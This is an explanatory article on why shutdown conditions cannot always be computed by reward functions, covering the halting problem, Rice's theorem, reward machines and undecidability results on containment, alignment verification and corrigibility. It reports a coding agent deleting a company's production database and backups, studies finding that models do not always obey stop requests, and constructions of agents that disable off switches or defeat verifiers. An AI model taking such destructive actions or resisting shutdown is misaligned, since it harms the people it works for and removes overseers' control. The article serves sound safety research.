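# Computability limits on specifying shutdown conditions in reward functions

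## What are reward functions, shutdown conditions and undecidable problems?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an artificial agent has done or observed. Developers train or build the agent to maximize the total of those numbers. A designer may want the rule to reward the agent for shutting down in certain situations and for working in all others. Whether a computer program can correctly identify those situations is a question for computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions programs can answer. The field's best-known result, the undecidability of the halting problem, concerns the similar question of whether a given program will ever stop.

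An assistant might write and run scripts on a company's servers to clear out old files, move tables between databases and restart services that have hung. Its designer wants the reward to specify when it must stop, such as before it runs a script that would delete customer records. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The outage lasted thirty hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, also blamed the cloud provider Railway, whose interface wiped the backups after the main database was deleted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. To write "stop before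 destroying the backups" into the reward, a designer would have needed a program that could work out what Railway's interface was going to do.

Corrigibility research studies how to build agents that accept correction and shutdown without preventing, provoking or evading them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* and set out criteria for it. They argued that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it achieves more of the goal if it keeps running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) ties the desired behaviour to specific circumstances, labelled *C*, which somebody has to write down. Present-day agents do not reliably stop even when plainly asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 63,000 stop requests during coding work and found that no model complied in every scenario,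 though most failure rates were low.

### Rewards, histories and shutdown conditions

In this field, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. For the server assistant, an observation might be the text that the last command printed, and an action might be the next command. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) assumes finitely many observations and actions, and calls a sequence of them, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots$, a history. In what follows, a history always ends at some step, so it is a finite string of symbols that a program can read. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action, given the history so far and the latest observation.

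The reward function attaches a number $R$ to each step. Because an agent can often give up a little reward now for more of it later, designers usually have it maximise the expected value of the discounted return from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, and it sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an assistant that receives one point at every step forever has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Suppose the designer adds a single reward for shutting down, after which the assistant receives nothing more. If that reward is 5, the assistant does better to keep working, but if it is 11, the assistant shuts down immediately, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

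The reward therefore has to depend on the situation, so the designer needs a shutdown condition, the rule that fixes in which situations the agent must stop. A shutdown classifier is a program that applies this condition and returns either "shut down" or "carry on". The classifier can run inside the agent or outside it. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which an outside observer supplies the reward, and such an observer could run the classifier on its own hardware. Computability theory sets the same limits in both places.

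Many reward functions depend only on the agent's latest step, but many shutdown conditions also depend on earlier steps. For example, "stop after the third failed login" requires a count of earlier failures. Bowling and colleagues show that if a designer's preferences between histories obey the standard axioms of rational choice, a suitable reward always exists, provided it may depend on the whole history. This reward equals the amount by which the latest step changes the history's value. They warn that an agent or observer with bounded resources may be unable to compute such a reward, since it can require complete memory of the past.

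More storage solves the problem for the login rule, because a short program can then read the record, count the failures and return an answer. The rule about customer records is harder because it depends on what a script will do once it runs, and even a complete history of past events may not be enough to determine that.

### Programs and the questions they can answer

Proving that no program can do something requires an exact definition of a program, and the usual one is the Turing machine. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) describes this machine as having a finite list of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At every step, the machine reads the symbol in its current cell, then follows a fixed table to write a symbol there, move one cell left or right, and change state. Two of the states are halting states.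 If the machine reaches either one, it stops, and whatever remains on the tape is its output.

A Turing machine can compute every function that a program in C or any other general-purpose language can compute. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can also carry out any procedure that a person could follow step by step with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it links an exact notion to an informal one, but every known model of mechanical calculation fits it. Fox extends the thesis to all physical systems, including quantum computers, and concludes that a more intelligent machine could answer some questions faster but could not compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. On that view, giving the shutdown classifier's job to a more intelligent AI does not help.

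Programs are also finite texts, so one program can take another as input. Every proof in this area relies on a universal machine, which takes the text of any program together with an input and simulates the program on that input.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every input and always finishes. "Does this script contain more than a hundred lines?" is decidable. A set is confirmable (textbooks say "computably enumerable") if some program eventually returns "yes" for every member and never for a non-member, on which it may run for ever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares such a program to a smoke alarm: "its alarm is conclusive, its silence is not." It also proves that a set is confirmable exactly when every member has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time, and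 no non-member has one. The search for a certificate may still run for ever.

Neither definition limits running time. A question counts as decidable even if the program that answers it takes longer than the age of the universe to finish.

### The halting problem

Does a given program ever stop when run on a given input? The answer is obvious for many programs, but far from obvious for some. Pérez-Acle uses the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. A version that stops when it finds such a number halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the conjecture was still open when he wrote.

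A program that solved the halting problem would therefore settle a good deal of mathematics. The proof that none exists takes a few lines, and Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in about its shortest form. Suppose that *D* is a program that decides halting. Build a second program, *q*, which takes the text of any program *p* as its input and does the following:

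1. It uses *D* to find out whether *p* halts when *p* receives its own text as input.
2. If *D* returns "yes", *q* enters an endless loop.
3. If *D* returns "no", *q* stops at once.

Suppose we run *q* on its own text. If *D* returns "yes, *q* halts on *q*", then *q* loops forever, so *D* is wrong. If *D* returns "no", then *q* halts, so *D* is wrong again. If *D* never returns an answer, it isn't a decider, because a decider must always finish. The argument doesn't depend on how *D* works, so it rules out every candidate.

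Adding the troublesome case to a list of exceptions does not repair *D*, because the result is a new program, *D′*, and a new *q′* can be built from it that defeats it in the same way. The construction requires that *q* can contain a working copy of *D*, or at least run one and read the result.

Although the halting problem is undecidable, running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. The number of steps it took is a certificate, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps. No general procedure can confirm that a program which is still running will never halt. If such a procedure existed, it could be run alternately, one step at a time, with the procedure that confirms halting. Every program either halts or does not, so one of the two would eventually return "yes". That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

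Writers commonly credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with the halting problem and the self-referential proof that it is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the phrase "halting problem" nor that proof in the paper. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, and the word "halt" does not appear. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, partly because he proved that a closely related problem is undecidable, namely whether a given program will ever print a given symbol.

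The link between printing and halting is a good first example of a reduction, a computable translation of one question into another that keeps the answer. Start with a program *p* and an input *w*. Write a new program that runs *p* on *w* with its output suppressed and, if that run ever ends, prints an asterisk. The new program prints an asterisk exactly when *p* halts on *w*. Anyone who could decide the printing question could therefore decide halting, by making the translation and reading off the answer, and so the printing question is undecidable too. (A proof that predicting harm is undecidable uses the same device, with a harmful act in place of the asterisk.)

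To show that a new question is hard, a reduction translates a question already known to be hard into the new one. Translating the new question into halting would show only that it is no harder than halting, which is also true of many easy questions. Reductions can also show that a set is not confirmable. If non-halting translates into membership of a set, a program that confirmed the set's members would also confirm non-halting, which no program can do.

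### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers properties of what programs compute, such as "returns the square of its input" or "gives an answer on every input". Such a property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property.

The proof is another reduction. We first assume that a program which never halts lacks the non-trivial property in question. Some program *b* must have the property, because it is non-trivial. Given *p* and *w*, we can write a new program that runs *p* on *w*, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like *b*. If *p* halts on *w*, the new program computes what *b* computes and so has the property. If *p* does not halt on *w*, the new program never finishes running *p*, so it computes nothing and lacks the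 property. A decider for the property would therefore decide halting. If the never-halting program does have the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation, and a decider for either one is a decider for both.

Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, meaning the relation between its inputs and outputs, and not to how the program is written. Fox gives the example of whether a Turing machine has exactly twelve states. Some machines do and others do not, so the property is non-trivial, but one can decide it by counting the states. The theorem also does not cover running time, because two programs can compute the same squares while one takes a second and the other a year. In the case of the server assistant, a simple text search can determine whether a script contains a delete command. Whether the script will ever carry out a deletion depends on its behaviour, and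 the theorem applies to that question if the commands a script issues count as part of its output.

However, as Fox also points out, a property can be about a program's text and still be undecidable. One example is "has an even number of lines and halts on every input". Adding a blank line changes whether the number of lines is even but not whether the program halts. A program that decided the combined property could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts on every input, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

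The theorem also rules out only a single method that can always correctly determine what any program will do. Complete knowledge of a particular program is still possible. For example, an engineer can read a ten-line clean-up script and prove that it leaves the customer table alone, and can do the same for a much longer script if its structure is clear enough.

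## What would the reward function have to decide?

An engineer can approve a single clean-up script by reading it, but a reward function has to score whatever the assistant does without human review. The difficulty depends on how the shutdown condition is worded. "Classify which action sequences require shutdown" can mean four different tasks, only one of which is clearly computable.

### Four tasks under one description

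Suppose the assistant must stop if it has deleted the backups. The shutdown classifier searches the history for a successful delete command aimed at the backup store. The history is a finite string, so the search always ends. This condition may be tedious to program, and it is met too late to save the backups, but checking it does not involve the halting problem.

The designer would rather stop the assistant earlier, when it has started a script that will eventually delete the backups. The history is still finite and may even include the script's full text, but the classifier now has to predict a deletion that could come after any number of steps. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues study a task of this form in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Their function Harm(*R*, *D*) takes a program *R* and its input *D* and decides whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. To show why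 such prediction is suspect, Pérez-Acle takes the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and has it perform a forbidden operation if it finds one. On the company's servers, that operation would be deleting the backups. The script is only a few lines long, yet a classifier that was always right about such scripts would settle the conjecture.

Before installing the assistant, the company might want to know that no request from any employee could lead it to delete the backups. This requires judging the assistant's program over all inputs, which is harder than judging a record. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume a computable judge function that takes one input and one output and always returns "true" or "false". They show that, even with such a judge, no program can take the code of an arbitrary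 AI model and determine whether the judge would approve the model's output on every input.

The designer may want the assistant to work indefinitely and answer every request eventually, and may want to shut it down if it is going to leave some request unanswered forever. No finite history can show whether it will, because the assistant might answer an open request at the very next step, and even one that has answered every request so far might fail to answer a later one. The classifier would have to work from the assistant's program instead.

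In the table below, "suspect" means that the task asks about a computation with no fixed end, as the halting problem does.

| Task | Shutdown condition for the assistant | What the classifier reads | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a record | It has deleted the backups | The history so far | Yes |
| Predict an outcome | The script it has started will some day delete them | The history and the script | Suspect |
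| Judge a program | Some request would lead it to delete them | The assistant's program | Suspect |
| Judge endless behaviour | It will leave some request unanswered for ever | The assistant's program | Suspect |

Two people who disagree about whether shutdown conditions are computable can therefore both be right, if one is thinking of conditions that check records and the other of conditions that depend on predictions.

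### Stating a condition and checking it

A suspect condition need not be vague. Let $B(p,t)$ mean that program $p$ performs the forbidden operation within $t$ steps. Anyone can check this by running $p$ for $t$ steps and looking. The requirement that $p$ never performs the operation is then

$$\forall t\ \neg B(p,t),$$

or "for every number of steps $t$, no deletion within $t$ steps". The requirement to answer every request is barely longer. If $A(p,n,t)$ means that $p$ answers request $n$ within $t$ steps, it reads $\forall n\,\exists t\ A(p,n,t)$: for every request there is some number of steps within which the answer arrives.

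Both formulas are exact, and every program either satisfies them or does not. Pérez-Acle, who uses both, points out that such a rule can have a short exact description in ordinary arithmetic and still lack a checking procedure. Each single $B(p,t)$ is decidable, but "for every $t$" requires infinitely many checks, and no program can finish them one at a time. A reader can sometimes settle all the checks at once, as when a script contains no delete command and cannot call other programs. No method can do this for every script, because it would solve the halting problem.

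A designer can write a clear shutdown condition into a safety policy and still be unable to write it into a reward function. A training algorithm adjusts the agent according to the numbers it receives, so it needs a number for every case in finite time. A condition that can only be confirmed, never ruled out, is not enough, because the classifier may run forever on a harmless script, which also needs a reward.

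Developers who train language models to write code already face this problem, because a generated program may loop forever. The training system in *Agnostics* (2025) gives a program a reward of 1 if it reproduces a set of example outputs, and 0 if it fails or runs out of time. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the time limit at three times what a reference solution needs, but never below 10 seconds or above 30. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also limits the checking of formal proofs, to 30 seconds for programs in the language Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, a tool that verifies Python programs, and counts a timeout as a failure to verify. In each system, the developers want correct programs but reward passing within the limit, which they can check, so a correct program that takes too long scores no better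 than a wrong one.

### Why a condition on sequences needs memory

Even judging a record is difficult, because the reward function in the usual form of reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) doesn't receive one. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state of the environment, the action taken there and the next state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. They assumed a finite environment and considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of action sequences. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. One example is crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

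Another of their examples has only two states, and it carries over to the server assistant. Suppose that servers A and B each hold a copy of the same backup. The assistant visits A and then B, and on each server it either deletes the copy or keeps it. It has to free some space without losing the data, so it must delete exactly one copy. If the state records only which server the assistant is on, a Markov reward consists of four numbers: $r_A(\text{delete})$, $r_A(\text{keep})$, $r_B(\text{delete})$ and $r_B(\text{keep})$. The returns of the two acceptable plans add up to

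$$[r_A(\text{delete})+\gamma r_B(\text{keep})]+[r_A(\text{keep})+\gamma r_B(\text{delete})],$$

and the returns of the two unacceptable plans add up to

$$[r_A(\text{delete})+\gamma r_B(\text{delete})]+[r_A(\text{keep})+\gamma r_B(\text{keep})].$$

The two sums contain the same four terms, so they are equal, and the acceptable plans cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. If the designer chooses the numbers so that the acceptable plans tie for the highest return, deleting both copies also gives that return.

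The obstacle here is a lack of memory, not computability. A program can apply the rule if it stores one bit recording whether the assistant has already deleted a copy. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that determines whether a Markov reward exists for a given task in a finite environment, and constructs one if it does. A designer can also avoid the problem by settling for one acceptable plan, for instance by rewarding only deletion on A and keeping on B. Still, tasks without a Markov reward are not rare. In experiments with small environments, mostly of four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. Their proof works by counterexample and does not describe all such tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for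 a Markov reward to exist for three classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve attitudes to risk.

A reward that depends on the whole history avoids the limit, as Bowling and colleagues' theorem implies, but it is hard to learn from. With ten possible observation-action pairs at each step, there are $10^{20}$ different twenty-step histories, and an agent will almost never see the same one twice.

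### Reward machines

Most shutdown conditions depend on only a few facts about the past, and a reward machine stores only those facts. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton, which is roughly a Turing machine without the tape. It has a finite set of states $U$, including a starting state. After each action, a labelling function lists which events from a fixed set have just occurred, such as "bought storage" or "deleted a copy". The machine looks up its current state and these events in a table, moves to the next state, and outputs a reward.

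In the main example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office from that second state ends the task with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration at any time ends it with no reward. The reward for entering the office depends on both the robot's position and the machine's state. If $S$ is the set of environment states and $U$ is the set of machine states, the reward is not Markov over $S$ but is Markov over $S \times U$. The agent can therefore use standard learning algorithms, provided it can observe the machine's state as well as the environment's.

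A spending cap works in the same way. Suppose the assistant can buy extra storage in blocks of $100 and must shut down once it has spent $500. The machine needs six states: $0, $100, $200, $300, $400 and "cap reached". It starts at $0, and each purchase moves it up by the amount spent, so spending $200 takes it from $100 to $300. Any purchase that brings the total to $500 or more moves it to "cap reached", where it stays. In the five lower states, the machine outputs a reward for each finished job and none for shutting down. In "cap reached", it outputs a reward only for shutting down, which ends the task.

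The automaton stays finite because every total of $500 or more shares one state. Even counting in cents would take only 50,001 states. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the same merging to analyse a payments assistant with a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. Tracking separate limits takes more states than tracking a single one. With ten suppliers and a $500 cap for each, the automaton has to track ten totals at once, which takes $6^{10}$ states, or about 60 million. If the assistant may deal with any number of suppliers, no finite automaton is large enough, and Ray's model gives each recipient a separate counter. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, handle such conditions by writing the reward in a monitoring language with built-in memory.

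Other rules also need more than a finite automaton. If the assistant must restore as many tables as it removed before it shuts down, and that number has no limit, the machine needs a counter with no maximum. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds such counters. If the assistant must undo its changes in reverse order, the machine needs a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds one. The extra memory makes learning harder. With four kinds of change and up to twenty changes to undo, more than a trillion different stacks are possible. But the agent needs to see only the top entry to retrace its steps, which leaves five cases to distinguish, including the empty stack.

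A machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. If the designer also lets it take any number of steps between two events, it may never finish processing an event, and the halting problem applies to the reward function again. Bester and colleagues avoid unlimited counts by fixing the maximum length of a task. If a task lasts at most 1,000 steps and no step adds more than one to a counter, the counter never passes 1,000, so a large finite automaton could replace the machine.

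However much memory it has, a machine of this kind reacts only to events that have already occurred, so it can judge a record of what a script has done but cannot tell what the script will do tomorrow. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts reward machines, which cannot express requirements on infinite sequences, with linear temporal logic, a formal language that has operators for "always" and "eventually". In that logic, a designer can write that the assistant eventually answers every request. However, the formula is true or false of a whole infinite run, so it does not supply a number at any particular step. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do. They found that reward machines and temporal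 logic can each express tasks that the other cannot, and that no option was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Saying what counts as harm

A reward machine for the rule about backups works only if its labelling function detects deletions. A function that checked only for commands aimed at the backups could have missed the PocketOS deletion, in which the cloud provider's interface wiped them. The right label for that event is also debatable. The company later got its data back, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A condition such as "stop if you have destroyed customer data" does not specify whether losing the data for thirty hours counts as destruction.

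These questions concern what the designer wants, and the undecidability proofs assume answers to them. Alfonseca and colleagues start from a "best-case scenario" in which a precise programming language already contains perfectly reliable rules against harm, and they treat harm as an explicit operation that a program can call. Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Melo and colleagues use the field's terms, in which outer alignment means defining the judge function so that it captures what people value, and inner alignment means establishing that a model satisfies that function. Their proof concerns inner alignment, but they expect defining the judge to be the main difficulty in practice.

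Either difficulty can occur without the other. Ray's payments assistant has a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Checking an email the assistant has written means judging a finite text, which involves no endless computation, but only a fallible judge can say whether the text contains personal information. Everyone can agree on what breaks the rule "Never delete the backup volume", but no program can predict for every script whether it will break the rule. A perfect definition of harm would not remove the undecidability, because the proofs need only one operation that everybody agrees is harmful.

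## How does the halting problem enter a shutdown condition?

To prove that no program can predict harm in every case, Alfonseca and colleagues place an operation that everyone agrees is harmful after an arbitrary computation, so that the harm occurs exactly when the computation finishes. The operation could, for example, delete a company's server backups. A program that could predict the harm in every case could also predict whether any computation finishes, which would solve the halting problem.

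### The reduction, step by step

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Its input is the text of any program *T* together with an input *I* for that program, and it does the following:

1. It runs *T* on *I*.
2. It performs HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches its second line and does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*. Suppose some program computed Harm(*R*, *D*) for every program *R* and input *D*. We could run it with HaltHarm as *R* and the pair (*T*, *I*) as *D* to find out whether *T* halts on *I*. This would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which is impossible, so no program computes Harm.

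The argument carries over to a reward function. Suppose the designer wants the server assistant to receive 1 for shutting down if the script it has started will delete the backups unless somebody stops it, and 0 for shutting down otherwise. (The words "unless somebody stops it" are needed because a timely shutdown might prevent the deletion and so falsify the prediction.) Let $r(h,\text{off})$ be the reward for shutting down after history $h$. Given any *T* and *I*, one could then proceed like this:

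1. Write a script $s_{T,I}$ that simulates *T* on *I*, discards the result and then deletes the backups.
2. Write out a history $h_{T,I}$ in which the assistant has just started this script.
3. Compute $r(h_{T,I},\text{off})$.
4. Answer "*T* halts on *I*" if the reward is 1, and "*T* does not halt on *I*" if it is 0.

The last step gives the right answer because

$$r(h_{T,I},\text{off})=1 \iff s_{T,I}\ \text{deletes the backups} \iff T\ \text{halts on}\ I.$$

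The first two steps only produce text and don't run the script, so a program can complete them quickly whatever *T* does. If a program could also carry out the third step, the procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. No program can therefore compute all of these rewards, though each has a definite correct value.

Any two numbers that a program can tell apart would reveal the answer, just as 1 and 0 do. A reward that is the same in both cases is easy to compute but gives the assistant no information about when to stop.

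The proof shows only that every classifier gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for some script. A classifier can still be right about many scripts, as with halting itself.

The designer could know every line of the assistant's code and still face an undecidable question, provided that the assistant will run any script it receives. Throughout the proof, *R* is the same short program, HaltHarm, and only its input changes.

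### Where the proof uses each assumption

Alfonseca and colleagues state most of their assumptions openly. The table adds what happens to the argument when one of them fails.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts can express any computation | Step 1, where *T* may be any program | If every loop has a fixed length, every script ends, and simulating it gives the answer |
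| Running time has no limit | The link between deletion and halting, since a deletion counts however late it comes | Simulating the script up to the limit gives the answer |
| The simulated part is harmless | The case in which *T* never halts, where the script must do no harm | "Shut down" no longer shows that *T* halts |
| The language has a named harmful operation | The last line of the script | Nobody can write that line |
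| The classifier always answers | Step 3, which has to finish | A program can simulate the script and return "shut down" if a deletion comes |
| The classifier never errs | Step 4, which relies on the answer | A program can return "shut down" every time |

The assumption about running time allows for very long runs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and a six-state machine, found by Pavel Kropitz in 2010, that halts after more than $10^{36534}$ steps. If the six-state machine is *T*, the correct answer is "shut down", but no physical server could last long enough to reach the deletion, and a company concerned only about the coming year does not need that answer.

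Alfonseca and colleagues justify treating the simulated part as harmless by pointing out that a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. On a server, the script has to create this isolation, because *T* might be a program that deletes files. The script can simulate *T* so that *T*'s commands change only a pretend file system.

The definition of harm can also break this assumption. Suppose the company regards any script that occupies a server forever as harmful. Then $s_{T,I}$ is harmful whether or not *T* halts, and the proof fails. The proof works again if we use a script that simulates *T* on *I* and then stops. Under the wider definition, this script is harmful exactly when *T* does not halt, so a perfect classifier would again decide the halting problem.

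The last assumption, that the classifier never errs, means that it must not miss a script that will delete the backups and must not stop the assistant over a script that won't. Either requirement is trivial on its own, since a program that always returns "shut down" meets the first and one that always returns "carry on" meets the second. Only the combination is undecidable, so the result depends on the words "exactly when" in the shutdown condition.

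### What follows for containment

Alfonseca and colleagues derive a corollary from the theorem about harm. It concerns containing a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their controller computes Harm(*R*, *D*), then blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. Since no program computes Harm, they conclude that containment is incomputable.

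The corollary depends on this definition of containment. A controller that blocks every program would keep everybody safe, but it does not meet the definition because it also blocks harmless programs. The controller must also decide before the program starts, so the corollary does not cover one that monitors a running program and intervenes just before the harmful operation.

To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains a harmful operation. These abilities alone do not make a particular machine's behaviour undecidable. A machine could run any program and yet be built so that it never performs the harmful operation, in which case a controller that always let it run would be correct. The corollary rules out a single controller that works for every such machine, but it leaves open whether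 the agents people actually build resemble arbitrary programs.

A classifier need not run a program to judge whether it is harmful, although Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a solution "must simulate the execution" of the program in isolation, because checking for harm must not itself cause harm. If a script begins with an endless empty loop and only then deletes the backups, a classifier can recognise the loop from the text and correctly return "carry on", whereas a simulation would never finish. Simulation is also possible in theory, contrary to what their abstract suggests, since a universal machine can simulate any program. The difficulty is that somebody watching an unfinished simulation may be unable to tell whether it will ever end. The theorem rules out a perfect classifier of any kind, including one that analyses the code, searches for proofs or has learned from examples, so it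 is stronger than the claim about simulation.

### Does Rice's theorem give the same result?

Later in the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues argue more briefly that Rice's theorem makes any non-trivial property of a Turing machine undecidable, giving "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. This version of the theorem is too broad, as Fox's example of counting a machine's states shows. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that the correct version still covers alignment, because safety is a property of what a system does, not of its source code.

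Fox thinks that some of the traits people want in a machine also depend on how it computes. One such trait is speed, since Fox suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, even if the answers were impressive. Another is secrecy. A machine might write dangerous information on its tape, erase it and then give a harmless output, but anyone watching the tape could copy the information. A second machine could give the same output without ever writing the information down. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a machine's input-output behaviour, so Fox concludes that it cannot settle whether containment is decidable, and that the question remains open.

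Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but Alfonseca and colleagues do not use it to prove their result about harm. Their direct reduction also works for Fox's stricter notion of containment, as long as a machine can simulate *T* without leaking anything. A machine that runs this simulation and then outputs the secret is contained exactly when *T* never halts, so containment is also undecidable. The question stays open only if "leak" is defined so broadly that the simulation itself might count as one.

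### A model that contradicts its verifier

The reduction from halting shows that every classifier fails on some script, but it does not identify the script. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the journal version of their 2024 preprint, describe how to construct a failure for any given verifier. Their verifier *V* reads the code of an AI model and of the judge function, and should return "true" exactly when the judge would approve the model's output on every input. The model that defeats it, *M′*, contains a copy of *V*. On at least one input, *M′* does the following:

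1. It runs *V* on its own code and the code of the judge.
2. If *V* returns "true", *M′* gives an output that the judge rejects.
3. If *V* returns "false", *M′* gives an output that the judge approves.

This is the program *q* from the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, except that it produces a rejected output instead of looping forever. *M′* can obtain its own code by copying the part of the computer's memory that holds the running program. It could also use the technique behind quines, which are programs that print their own text without reading it from anywhere.

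The third step needs a small repair. Melo and colleagues let *M′* behave like some ordinary model *M* on most inputs. If *M* gives a rejected output on one of those inputs, the verdict "false" is correct. To make the verdict wrong, *M′* has to give approved outputs on every input whenever *V* returns "false". It can do this by trying outputs one after another until it finds an approved one. This search always succeeds because Melo and colleagues assume that the judge always answers and approves at least one output for each input.

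A script can defeat a shutdown reward in the same way. The script computes the reward for shutting down after the history in which the assistant has just started that script. A reward of 1 is supposed to mean that the script will delete the backups, but the script exits without deleting them if the reward is 1 and deletes them if it is 0.

The company might try to prevent this by hiding the reward function's code from the assistant. The assistant would then be less likely to write such a script, but the script would still be possible, and the reward function would still be wrong about it. HaltHarm contains no copy of the classifier and is not designed to defeat it, so the undecidability does not depend on an agent trying to deceive its overseers.

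Melo and colleagues also give a formal proof by reduction. They build a model that simulates an arbitrary program and has the desired property only if the program halts. This treats a model that never answers as misaligned, but one could also treat it as aligned, since it never produces an output for the judge to reject. The proof still works on that reading if the model is changed to give a rejected output after the simulation, because it is then misaligned exactly when the program halts. Alignment is undecidable either way, but the designer still has to choose a reading. For example, an assistant that hangs forever has obeyed "never delete the backups" but broken "answer every request".

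### Will the agent ever resist shutdown?

The designer may worry more about the off switch than the backups, and want to shut the assistant down if it is ever going to disable that switch. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that this kind of question is undecidable too. Nayebi considers a hacking scenario in which an attacker may overwrite an agent's values, and somebody then has to determine whether the altered agent is still corrigible.

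Under Nayebi's definition of corrigibility, an agent must shut down on request. It must not disable, hide or press its own off switch, or take actions that increase the expected loss of human control. Any agents it creates must follow the same rules, and it must pursue its task within these limits. The set EVERBAD contains every pair of an agent and an environment in which the agent has a nonzero chance of ever violating this definition. Nayebi's Proposition 4 states that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the pair belongs to EVERBAD.

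The proof takes an arbitrary program *P* and builds an agent that commits a violation if *P* halts and otherwise idles. For example, the agent can simulate one step of *P* per round and disable its off switch if the simulation ends. Nayebi pairs this agent with a dummy environment. The pair belongs to EVERBAD exactly when *P* halts, so a program that decided EVERBAD would also solve the halting problem.

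The choice of environment matters more than the short proof suggests. Because the definition also requires the agent to pursue its task, idling could be a violation, and the pair would then belong to EVERBAD whether or not *P* halts. So no behaviour in the dummy environment may earn more than idling. This environment plays the same role as the harmless simulation in HaltHarm.

The proposition also requires an unlimited number of rounds, although the definition of corrigibility fixes a number *T* in advance. Nayebi shows separately that an efficient check is possible when the number of rounds is fixed.

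Corrigibility appeals to designers partly because it does not require them to write down everything that people value. "Has disabled the off switch" is far easier to define than "has harmed humans". Proposition 4 shows that whether an agent will ever disable its off switch is still undecidable, because "ever" sets no time limit.

### Would a more powerful overseer help?

Computability theorists study imaginary overseers using oracles, hypothetical devices that correctly answer every question of one kind, even if no program could. With an oracle for the halting problem, the company could find out whether any given ordinary script will ever delete the backups. It would alter the script to halt only when it reaches a deletion, then ask the oracle whether the altered script halts.

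Nayebi's Corollary 1 covers the case in which the agents can also use the oracle. Suppose that a program *D*, with the oracle's help, decides halting for every program that can call the oracle. The program *q* from the halting proof is still a counterexample, because *q* can call the oracle too. A stronger oracle could decide halting for these programs, but if the agents can use it too, the same argument applies and the overseer still cannot decide halting for every agent.

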